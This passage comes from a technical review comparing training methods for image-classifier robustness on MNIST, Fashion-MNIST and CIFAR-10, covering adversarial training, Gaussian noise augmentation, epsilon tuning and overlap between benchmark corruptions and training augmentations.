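Schott and colleagues conclude that Mądry's network does little better than simple rounding. The median L-infinity distance to an error supports this, at 0.34 for both, but at the standard limit of 0.3 Mądry's network is still 24 points ahead. An attacker who can change any 12 pixels fools Mądry's network on every image. Salt-and-pepper noise, which is similar to the impulse noise in MNIST-C, fools it with fewer than a third of the pixels needed to fool the plain network.

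Other experiments had mixed results with building thresholding in by hand. Mądry and colleagues tried to copy their network's techniques without adversarial training, but PGD attacks on the resulting networks succeeded on every test image. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) added explicit thresholding filters to networks, which then became robust to L-infinity attacks with far fewer training images. The filters gave the networks no new abilities, since the original design could have learned them, as Mądry's network did.

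Like rounding, thresholding can mask gradients. Mądry and colleagues reported a median L2 distance above 5 for their network. Schott and colleagues reduced this to 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels. The number of thresholding filters is a poor guide to gradient masking, though. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) finds that networks with many single-weight filters are often vulnerable to gradient-free attacks, but sometimes a network with more of them resists these attacks better than one with fewer.

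Perfect thresholding would make a model too robust. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a model that rounds pixels at 0.5 and so is unaffected by L-infinity changes of up to about 0.5. Changes within this limit can make one digit look like another to a person, but the rounded image stays the same, so the model confidently gives the old label.

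### Gaussian noise on MNIST

If thresholding is the cause, noise should do little harm until it is strong enough to push pixels across the threshold. With σ = 0.1, almost no black or white pixels cross 0.5. With σ = 0.3, about 4.8% do, or about 37 of the 784 pixels in an image.

Ford and colleagues tested Mądry's network at the higher level and on three other random changes:

| | Plain network | Adversarially trained network |
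|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, p = 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise limited to 100 common patterns, σ = 0.3 | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random smooth shifts of the pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

In ordinary Gaussian noise, the adversarially trained network makes seven times as many errors as the plain one. Noise along the 100 directions in which MNIST images vary most looks more like pen strokes. The adversarially trained network does better only on smooth shifts, which move parts of a stroke without adding specks to the background. It doesn't fit the flat-boundary formula, because its errors are far away in L-infinity distance but its accuracy in noise is poor. Ford and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the thresholds.

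Schott and colleagues' noise results probably look different because their test is closer to a worst case than to average accuracy at a fixed σ. They measured the smallest Gaussian noise that caused an error, probably by trying many noise samples on each image and keeping the smallest one that worked. The median L2 norms were nearly equal, at 5.2 for the plain network and 5.4 for Mądry's. Ford and colleagues' plain network, however, still classified 96.9% of MNIST images correctly under noise with σ = 0.3, which has a norm of at least 5.9, above both medians.

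### Training on noise

Gaussian augmentation raises accuracy on MNIST-C. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a trained network of Mądry's design with added noise. Average accuracy on MNIST-C was highest at a σ of about 0.5, which is strong noise with a typical L2 norm of about 9.5 after clipping. In the published version of the paper, Rusak and colleagues explain that weaker noise leaves images too similar to clean ones, while stronger noise makes the network specialise in that noise.

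They also developed adversarial noise training, which searches for the most damaging kind of noise:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p_\phi}\Big[L\big(\theta,\, \mathrm{clip}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big], \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \varepsilon$$

Here *p* is a noise distribution with adjustable parameters φ. Ordinary adversarial training finds a separate perturbation for each image, but this method finds one distribution for all images and then draws from it at random. The steps are:

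1. A small generator network turns Gaussian noise into noise with another distribution. It handles each pixel separately, so it cannot draw patterns.
2. The program scales the noise to a fixed L2 norm, which was 10 on MNIST.
3. Training alternates between raising the classifier's loss by changing the generator and lowering it by changing the classifier.
4. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator and 20% gets noise from earlier ones, so that the classifier does not forget them.
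5. At regular intervals, a new generator starts from scratch, because an old one can get stuck on a weak kind of noise.

| Accuracy (%), Mądry's design | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Mean of 15 corruptions | 86.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Impulse noise | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| Motion blur | 94 | 97 | 97 |
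| Brightness | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Fog | 50 | 91 | 91 |
| Translation | 57 | 56 | 55 |

MNIST-C has no Gaussian noise in its main set, but its shot noise and impulse noise also change each pixel independently and so overlap with the training noise. They contribute little to the gain, since Gaussian training still raises the mean from 85.3% to 91.5% when they are excluded. About half of the total gain comes from fog, on which this design is unusually weak. The improvement over Mu and Gilmer's plain network, which scores 90.7%, is less than two points. Motion blur errors fall from 6% to 3%, although neither method used blur in training.

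On MNIST-C, searching for damaging noise worked no better than using well-tuned Gaussian noise. Both averages may be slightly too high, because Rusak and colleagues appear to have chosen σ by its MNIST-C score and the norm for adversarial noise by a similar search.

Training with noise also improved accuracy under attack. With an L-infinity limit of 0.1, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 73.6% after training with Gaussian noise and to 76.3% after training with adversarial noise. With an L2 limit of 1.5, it rose from 73.2% to 89.2% and 90.4%, respectively. The attacks may have been too weak for these accuracies to be reliable, since Schott and colleagues reduced the accuracy of their own plain network to 8% at the same L2 limit by combining many attacks.

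A classifier can do much better when it is trained on the test corruptions. When Mu and Gilmer fine-tuned their plain network on one corruption at a time, it scored at least 98.5% on each, including 99.28% on motion blur. Karatsiolis and Kamilaris report an average error of 2.59% on MNIST-C, compared with 7.6% for noise training, but their method adapts to unlabelled corrupted images. It updates the network's internal averages on those images and trains a second network to reproduce the resulting features. The method is useful when corrupted images are available before deployment, but its results do not measure robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

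### Noise inside a Fashion-MNIST network

On Fashion-MNIST, Preble and colleagues added noise to a network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The unstructured noise described earlier, which is equally strong in every direction, did nothing for motion blur. They also designed structured noise, which is strongest in the directions in which a corruption moves the activations:

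1. Train a small convolutional network on clean images.
2. Run clean and blurred copies of the training images through it, and record how the blur changes the activations of the second layer.
3. Compute the covariance of these changes, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.
4. Add Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer, freeze the network up to that point and retrain the later layers on clean images for ten epochs.

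The later layers should then learn to ignore the directions in which blur moves the activations. The table gives mean accuracy over ten runs, with all noise types scaled to the same average variance. Diagonal noise keeps each activation's variance but removes the correlations between activations.

| Corruption, severity 4 | No noise | Unstructured | Diagonal | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 30% | 29% | 29% | 64% |
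| Gaussian noise | 59% | 62% | 70% | 82% |
| Impulse noise | 57% | 69% | 72% | 82% |

For motion blur, the whole gain comes from the correlations, which makes sense because blur changes neighbouring pixels together. However, each network in the table was tested on the same corruption and severity that its noise was based on. Noise based on another corruption gave little or no protection against motion blur. Since the method needs blurred training images anyway, the later layers could instead be trained on those images directly. Preble and colleagues do not report that comparison, so simple training on blur might achieve more than the 64%.

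They compare their method with Gaussian augmentation and PGD training only under attack. Against PGD with ε = 0.1, adversarial training reached 74% and structured noise 57%. Against weak and moderate attacks, Gaussian augmentation with σ = 0.45 protected about as well as noise in the later layers, but structured noise in the second layer worked better against strong attacks. Combining structured noise with augmentation at σ = 0.25 worked better than either method alone, particularly against strong attacks.

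Some of the paper's accuracy figures under AutoPGD, a self-adjusting version of PGD, are inconsistent. The text gives 55% for structured noise and 24% for unstructured noise at ε = 0.166, but the table gives 33% and 4% at ε = 0.16. The figures in the text closely match other results in the paper for ε = 0.10, so the ε given with them is probably wrong.

Preble and colleagues expect Gaussian augmentation to have little or no effect on corruptions such as blur, because unstructured noise inside the network had none. But Gaussian training on MNIST halved the errors on motion blur and greatly reduced those on fog, which gives some reason to doubt this. Their version also adds noise to the test images, unlike Rusak and colleagues', so the two could behave differently.

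The evidence on robust training for Fashion-MNIST is thin. It comes from one small network and includes no noise or blur scores for the two most common training methods. The MNIST results are a poor substitute because images of clothes have many shades of grey that thresholding would erase. Thresholding may therefore help adversarial training less on Fashion-MNIST, and the large losses on impulse noise and brightness seen on MNIST may not recur.

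## Robust training tested on CIFAR-10

There is far more evidence for CIFAR-10 than for Fashion-MNIST, but researchers disagree about whether adversarial training helps against corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that it helps on their version of CIFAR-10-C, where an ordinary network averaged 76.3% accuracy and the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on L-infinity attacks at 8/255 averaged 80.9%. Rusak and colleagues found that it lowered average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for a ResNet-152.

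About half of each loss in accuracy on ImageNet-C comes from two corruptions, fog and contrast. In fog, the ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 49.1% to 4.6%. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was also about 15 points less accurate on clean images, which accounts for much of its loss on ImageNet-C.

Whether adversarial training appears to improve robustness can depend on the metric. Yin and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on the same 15 corruptions as Ford and colleagues. Its average accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 77.3% for an ordinary network, but its mCE was 1.08, which is 8% worse than the ordinary network used as the baseline. The ordinary network makes few errors on brightness and fog, and adversarial training multiplied both error rates by more than 2.5. In the mCE, these large ratios outweigh the gains on noise.

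### The choice of epsilon

Kireev and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to ε. Earlier papers had tested published networks that were trained to resist attacks, and had not adjusted ε. Kireev and colleagues instead trained a ResNet-18 at several values of ε, using L-infinity limits. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 82.7% with ε = 1/255 and 73.8% with the usual 8/255, compared with about 74.5% for standard training. A larger ε lowers clean accuracy, which eventually lowers accuracy on corrupted images too.

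They found the same pattern with L2 attacks:

| Accuracy (%) by L2 training ε | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Motion blur | 79.1 | 79.4 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 75.3 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
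| Mean of 15 corruptions | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

The average result is best at ε = 0.1, a fifth of the usual limit for L2 attacks. The best value depends on the corruption. Results on impulse noise are best at 0.5, while results on fog and contrast get worse even at 0.01.

The benefit of such small perturbations is surprising, because Gaussian noise at severity 5 has an average L2 norm of 5.34, more than 50 times the perturbation limit that worked best in training. Kireev and colleagues suggest that the cause resembles the link between noise and adversarial examples described earlier, in which moving the nearest errors away from an image also reduces errors at much larger distances. They add that their case is more complex because CIFAR-10-C contains many kinds of change besides noise.

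They chose ε based on accuracy on the 15 test corruptions, which could have inflated the scores. But when they repeated the choice with the four validation corruptions, they got the same ε values for CIFAR-10.

Even at the same ε of 8/255, Ford and colleagues found a gain of 4.6 points, while Kireev and colleagues found a small loss. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks and training settings. The choice of corruptions is probably not the cause, since Ford and colleagues left out Gaussian noise, on which adversarial training helps most. Larger networks may benefit more. With ε tuned, L-infinity training raised the corruption accuracy of a Wide-ResNet-28-10, the design Ford and colleagues used, from 75.6% to 84.8%.

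A small ε helps less on larger photographs. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the best ε raised corruption accuracy from 47.5% to only 47.7% with L-infinity attacks and 48.4% with L2 attacks. Careful tuning avoids the large losses that Rusak and colleagues found, but the gains are so small that chance could explain them.

### Results for each corruption

Kireev and colleagues also compared adversarial training with several other methods on the same ResNet-18. Two of them need some explanation.

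AdvProp trains a network on both clean and adversarial images, with separate batch normalisation layers for each. These layers rescale the network's internal values using averages over a batch of images. At test time, the network uses only the normalisation layers for clean images.

Relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT) is Kireev and colleagues' own method. It starts from LPIPS, the distance that compares a network's internal responses to two images. Finding the worst image within an LPIPS limit is slow, because there is no simple way to move an image back inside the limit after each step. RLAT perturbs the internal responses directly instead. For a single layer, it solves

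$$\max_{\tilde\delta}\; L\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),\, y\big), \qquad \|\tilde\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

where φ is the part of the network up to that layer and *h* is the rest. The relaxation is that no real image has to produce the perturbed responses φ(*x*) + δ̃. In practice, RLAT perturbs the input and five later layers together, using one gradient step. Training took 1.8 hours, compared with 0.8 for standard training, 1.3 for ordinary adversarial training and 9.4 for Fast PAT, an earlier method based on LPIPS.

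The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities. Each method uses the setting that gave it the best corruption accuracy, which was σ = 0.05 for noise on every image and σ = 0.1 for noise on half of them.

| Accuracy (%) | Standard | Noise on all images | Noise on half | AdvProp | L2 adversarial | RLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.1 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 94.7 | 93.6 | 93.1 |
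| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 77.0 | 83.4 | 86.0 |
| Shot noise | 60.1 | 89.2 | 91.2 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| Impulse noise | 51.4 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 71.8 | 75.1 | 79.6 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.5 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 76.0 | 79.3 | 74.4 | 77.2 | 80.4 |
| Motion blur | 79.1 | 72.0 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| Zoom blur | 79.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 86.1 |
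| Snow | 82.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.2 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 88.2 | 77.5 | 76.7 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 58.4 | 66.3 | 68.6 | 63.5 | 62.6 |
| Elastic transformation | 84.4 | 80.2 | 86.3 | 87.9 | 86.9 | 87.2 |
| Pixelation | 76.7 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 89.9 | 90.2 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
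| Mean of 15 corruptions | 74.6 | 80.5 | 85.0 | 82.9 | 83.4 | 84.1 |

(The 15 AdvProp scores actually average 83.2%, so one of them or the published mean is probably a misprint.)

Adding Gaussian noise to half the training images gives the best average, but Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions, and the other two kinds of noise resemble it. Kireev and colleagues therefore include the results for Gaussian training only for illustration. On the 12 corruptions other than noise, adding noise to half the images, L2 adversarial training and RLAT are practically tied at 83.8% to 84.0%, compared with 80.1% for standard training. Adding noise to every image gives 79.4% on these corruptions, so its benefit is almost entirely on the noise corruptions.

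The half-noisy network and the three adversarial methods score within 0.1 points of each other on motion blur, about three points above standard training. Their scores on Gaussian noise differ by up to 13.8 points.

### Overfitting to one noise level

Adding noise to every training image raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 47.1% to 87.8% but lowered it on motion blur from 79.1% to 72.0%. Adding noise to only half the images raised both accuracies, to 90.8% and 82.2%. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to σ-overfitting, in which a network trained only on noisy images does best near its training noise level. Blurred photographs have almost no grain, so they look quite different from those training images. A network that also trains on clean images is less affected.

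Adversarial training probably avoids σ-overfitting because its perturbations are small. At the best setting, their L2 norm is 0.1, compared with 2.77 for noise with σ = 0.05, so the training images stay very close to clean ones. This would also explain why adding clean images to adversarial training did not help.

The effect is stronger on ImageNet-100. Adding noise to every image never helped, even at σ = 0.001, the smallest value Kireev and colleagues tried. Adding it to half the images raised corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 55.2% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.8 points. Some overfitting remained, as the network's loss peaked around σ = 0.2 at about 1.6 times its value at σ = 0.45.

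If the problem were only that the network sees a single noise level, varying σ during training should solve it. Ford and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both drew a new σ between 0 and 0.1 for each image, yet their networks also got worse on motion blur:

| Motion blur accuracy | Noise in training | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kireev and colleagues | σ = 0.05, every image | 79.1% | 72.0% |
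| Ford and colleagues | σ from 0 to 0.1, every image | 81.2% | 71.6% |
| Yin and colleagues | σ from 0 to 0.1, every image | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| Kireev and colleagues | σ = 0.1, half the images | 79.1% | 82.2% |
| Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet-C | σ = 0.5, half the images | 39% | 43% |

Accuracy fell in all three cases where every image had noise and rose in both cases where half the images were left clean. Including clean images therefore seems to matter more than varying the noise level. When σ varies evenly from 0 to 0.1, only a tenth of the images have noise below 0.01, which may be too few.

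The size of the loss is uncertain. Ford et al. and Yin et al. used the same network design and range of noise, but their noise-trained networks differ by 5.6 points on motion blur. That is far more than the choice of test images could explain.

### The frequency explanation

Half-noisy training improves accuracy on motion blur but lowers it on fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues explain these losses by the spatial frequencies a network relies on. Gaussian noise mostly hides fine detail, so a network trained on it learns to rely on low frequencies, and adversarial training has a similar effect. Networks trained either way should then do better on corruptions that mostly change high frequencies and worse on those that mostly change low ones, such as fog and contrast.

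One test added waves of brightness, one at a time and each with an L2 norm of 4, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The two robust networks did far better at high frequencies but slightly worse at the lowest. Another test added random noise filtered to a narrow band of frequencies and scaled to an L2 norm of 8. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either robust network. With high-frequency noise, the robust networks did much better.

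They also trained networks with a filter in front, which is applied to every image in training and testing. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, and a high-pass filter removes the lowest ones. The last column is for AutoAugment, which trains on a learned mixture of image transformations.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
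|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 47.4 | 76.2 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 72.1 | 84.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 95.3 |
| Mean of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 67.5 | 86.1 |

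The low-pass filter improves accuracy on noise and blur but reduces it on fog and contrast, as the explanation predicts. It also matches the average accuracy of Gaussian augmentation without using noise or attacks in training.

PGD perturbations against the ordinary network spread over all frequencies, while those against the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, like the images themselves. Removing high frequencies would not reliably protect the ordinary network, because it makes errors at nearly every frequency and an attacker can use lower ones.

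The explanation works less well for low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues created "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency, and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on actual fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at severity 1 and from 74.3% to 46.3% at severity 5. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information in a photograph. Accuracy may also have fallen because the benchmark's fog lowers the contrast of the image, which added noise does not do.

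The results on contrast may also have a simpler explanation. The corruption shrinks every pixel's difference from the image's average, so it weakens all frequencies in equal proportion. At severity 5, only 15% of each difference remains. Based on the distances that Kireev and colleagues measured, the remaining picture has an L2 norm of about 1.7, compared with 5.5 for noise with σ = 0.1. A network that has learned to ignore faint variations as noise may therefore ignore much of the picture. This fits the results by severity from Ford and colleagues. Their noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 90.5% at the mildest contrast level to 19.4% at the harshest, while the ordinary network's fell from 94.7% to 85.7%. The adversarially trained network, which never saw strong noise, fell only to 55.3%.

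### Does it explain motion blur?

The frequency explanation predicts the wrong result for Gaussian augmentation on motion blur. Blur removes fine detail, so a network that relies on broad shapes should still classify blurred images well. The low-pass network does, scoring 5.3 points higher than the ordinary one. But in the same experiment, Gaussian augmentation lowered the score by 3.6 points, and adversarial training made almost no difference.

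The effect of Gaussian augmentation can differ between types of blur. It raised accuracy on glass blur by 24 points, probably because glass blur shuffles nearby pixels and so adds false detail, much as noise does. Motion blur only weakens existing detail, so learning to ignore added detail does not necessarily help with it.

Motion blur makes edges and medium-sized shapes fainter along its direction, so a network that treats faint variations as noise might do worse on blur for the same reason it does worse on low contrast. None of these experiments tests that idea directly, and it cannot be the whole explanation, because half-noisy training improved results on motion blur but still lost 10 points on low contrast. The share of clean images in training predicts the motion blur results better than the frequency explanation does.

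### Combining many kinds of change

If each kind of augmentation has a weakness on its own, training on a variety of changes should help. AutoAugment's developers tuned it for clean accuracy, and Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because these resemble test corruptions. It still had the best average in their table and improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation. Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all the corruptions but one and tested each network on the one left out. Accuracy was 85% to 95% on the 13 corruptions they could test this way, which did not include motion blur. These networks have an advantage because the corruption left out often resembles one used in training, such as another blur.

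Patch Gaussian and AugMix, two other methods from 2019, were also designed for broader robustness. Patch Gaussian adds noise to only a small patch of each image, which leaves clean detail elsewhere for the network to use. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of an image. In Rusak and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-C, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 39.2% accuracy, Patch Gaussian 43.6% and AugMix 48.3%. Their own method, which adds noise to half of the training images, reached 49.4%, but AugMix led by 50.4% to 47.1% when they excluded the noise corruptions. They also note that one of AugMix's operations, which reduces the number of colour levels, looks similar to JPEG compression.

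Adversarial training can raise accuracy further when combined with these methods. On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues' ResNet-18 scored 88.6% with AugMix and its consistency term, which penalises different outputs for altered copies of the same image. Adding adversarial training with RLAT raised this to 89.6%. When they retrained RLAT alone with three random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.2 points, so a one-point gain is probably real. Their best score is about three points below the 92.78% of the leading entry on RobustBench's corruption track.

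### Recent adversarial training methods

Recent work still trains at the usual ε of 8/255, despite the evidence that a smaller value is better for corruptions. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes Adv-DPNP, which gives each class a prototype, a point in feature space that also serves as the classifier's weights for that class. Training updates the prototypes using only clean images, so that attacks cannot pull them out of place, and updates the rest of the network using both clean and adversarial images.

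On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 84.63% clean accuracy and 49.18% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.78% and 48.20% for ordinary adversarial training. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues describe its robustness to common corruptions as competitive with other adversarial training methods, which also produce networks with low clean accuracy. Average accuracy on corrupted images rarely exceeds clean accuracy, so a network with 84.63% on clean images is unlikely to match the 85.0% corruption accuracy of half-noisy training, let alone the 88.6% of AugMix. At this ε, a gain on CIFAR-10-C can make an attack-resistant network more useful, but adversarial training is still not the best choice for corruptions.

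*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* tests whether adversarially trained networks are less confident when they are likely to be wrong. It compares training methods under the same conditions on clean, attacked and corrupted images, combining each method with four kinds of augmentation, including AugMix. Several methods made networks more accurate under attack but worse at assigning lower confidence to errors than to correct answers. A system that rejects uncertain predictions will therefore catch fewer of these networks' mistakes.

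Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training improved confidence estimates on CIFAR-10-C. At ε = 1/255, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 16.6% to 10.8%, and it tended to fall further as ε rose. This does not necessarily contradict the previous result, because the two papers measure different things. On a balanced test set, a network that gives every class the same probability has no gap between confidence and accuracy, but its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

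## When these scores fail to rank training methods

Many papers test robustness with only a few corruptions, often just Gaussian noise and motion blur. The choice can decide which training method comes out ahead. Kireev and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 on L2 attacks with several values of ε and tested each version on CIFAR-10-C. These averages come from their accuracies for each corruption:

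| L2 ε in training | Gaussian noise and motion blur | All 15 corruptions | 13, without fog and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 63.1% | 74.6% | 73.5% |
| 0.05 | 78.7% | 81.9% | 83.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.9% | 79.4% | 83.0% |
| 1 | 76.9% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

On noise and motion blur, ε = 0.5 beats ε = 0.05 by about three points. Over all 15 corruptions, it loses by 2.5.

Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.5 improves accuracy on only four corruptions: impulse noise (by 13.3 points), glass blur (8.6), Gaussian noise (7.8) and shot noise (3.5). It lowers accuracy by 19.3 points on fog, 15.4 on contrast and an average of 4.1 on the other nine. Without fog and contrast, the two networks have nearly the same average accuracy.

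The two-corruption average gives Gaussian noise half the weight, while the three kinds of noise together make up a fifth of the full list of 15 corruptions. The average also hides the fact that motion blur alone favours the smaller ε, by 81.4% to 80.0%. Adversarial training with ε = 1 beats standard training by almost 14 points on the two corruptions but trails it by about one point on all 15.

These reversals are probably not due to chance. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rises and then falls smoothly over the nine values of ε tested, which would be unlikely if accuracy varied much between training runs.

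Which average is more useful depends on where the classifier will be used. A camera inside a badly lit factory won't be exposed to fog, so the two-corruption score may be the better guide there. But testing only noise and motion blur can't show that a method is more robust to corruptions in general.

The choice of severity can also change how training methods rank. AdvProp is more accurate than RLAT at severity 1 of CIFAR-10-C (91.5% against 91.1%) but less accurate at severity 5 (69.5% against 73.5%). On ImageNet-100-C, Fast PAT has a lower average accuracy than standard training (45.2% against 47.5%) but a higher accuracy at severity 5 (29.1% against 25.4%). The second comparison is inexact because the Fast PAT network is a larger ResNet-50.

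### Overlap between training and test

A corruption benchmark is meant to show how a classifier handles changes it has not seen. Mu and Gilmer measured how much the scores rise when the training images include the test corruption. They started with their plain MNIST network and fine-tuned it on different selections from their 31 corruptions:

| Fine-tuned on | Motion blur | Mean of the 15 in MNIST-C |
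|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training only) | 93.67% | 90.7% |
| All corruptions except the one tested | 94.71% | 92.2% |
| All 31 corruptions | 97.56% | 97.5% |
| Only the one tested | 99.28% | 99.1% |

Training on motion blur removes 89% of the errors on motion-blurred digits. Training on the 30 other corruptions removes only 16%, even though these include defocus, Gaussian, zoom and glass blur.

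The small gain in mean accuracy on unseen corruptions comes entirely from translated digits, where accuracy rises from 56.33% to 87.39%, probably because the other corruptions include similar changes of position and shape. On the remaining 14 corruptions, mean accuracy falls from 93.1% to 92.5%. Training on many corruptions can therefore make a network worse on a new one. The largest losses are on stripe, from 91.47% to 75.36%, and scaling, from 96.01% to 85.40%.

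Researchers usually remove the test corruptions from their training augmentations, but this does not remove all overlap. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie trained CIFAR-10 networks with one basic type of image transformation each, overlaying several randomly transformed copies of each picture. Overlaid copies of a shifted image look much like a blur, and the networks trained with geometric transformations did much better on motion blur than the baseline, even though none of the networks had seen it in training. Colour transformations brought no gain.

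To measure such similarity, they describe each transformation *t* by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer *h* of an ordinary network:

$$v(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x)) - h(x)\big]$$

The distance between a set of augmentations *A* and a corruption *c* is then the distance from the corruption's average to the closest augmentation:

$$d(A, c) = \min_{a \in A}\big\|\,v(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[v(c)]\,\big\|_2$$

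The distance is measured from a corruption to the closest augmentation, not the average one, because a network needs few examples of a corruption to learn it. When a network was trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise. Across 512 combinations of nine basic transformations, a smaller distance went with a lower error, and the rank correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

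Mintun and colleagues then built a second test set, CIFAR-10-C̄ ("C-bar"), from corruptions unlike those in CIFAR-10-C. They made 30 new corruptions and kept ten that were far from the old ones, chosen so that the new set was as hard overall as CIFAR-10-C for a network trained with default augmentation. They fixed the selection method before looking at results for any other augmentation.

| Error, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C̄ |
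|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 27.0% | 27.1% |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% |

AugMix still ranks first, but Patch Gaussian falls behind AutoAugment and loses about two thirds of its gain over the baseline. Patch Gaussian's noisy patches resemble the original benchmark's noise corruptions and glass blur, which shuffles pixels.

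As with fog and contrast, the ranking of Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment on the new test set depends on a single corruption. Under chromatic aberration, which adds coloured fringes to edges, Patch Gaussian raises the error from 42.9% to 59.5%, while AutoAugment lowers it to 31.8%. On the other nine corruptions, the two methods average 19.9% and 19.8%. The results on the new set are good evidence that gains shrink on unfamiliar corruptions, but weaker evidence about which of these two methods is better.

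*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports that data augmentation remains a dominant approach to corruption robustness, so overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions is still a concern. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to state clearly whether they trained on the benchmark's corruptions. Mintun and colleagues' results suggest that papers should also list augmentations that look similar to those corruptions.

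### Tuning on the test corruptions

Researchers can also fit a method to a benchmark without training on it, by trying several settings and keeping the one with the best test score. Kireev and colleagues did this for their main results and note that many earlier papers did too. Rusak and colleagues chose the σ of their training noise from nine values inspired by the noise levels in ImageNet-C.

When Kireev and colleagues chose ε again using the four validation corruptions, it stayed the same on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, ε changed only for L-infinity training, whose test accuracy stayed at 47.7%.

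Tuning a single number over a few values leaves little room to fit the test set by accident. If eight settings were equally good and repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, as RLAT's did, picking the highest-scoring one would inflate the score by about 0.3 points on average.

The check is less informative about unfamiliar corruptions because the validation corruptions closely resemble the test ones. For example, speckle noise is similar to shot noise, and Gaussian blur is similar to defocus blur. Mintun and colleagues therefore advise against relying on these validation corruptions, and suggest using validation corruptions that are dissimilar to the test ones.

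Unequal tuning distorts the rankings far more. L-infinity adversarial training scored 73.8% at the usual ε of 8/255 but 82.7% with a tuned ε, so a paper that tunes only its own method can report a gain of almost nine points that comes entirely from tuning.

### From small images to larger ones

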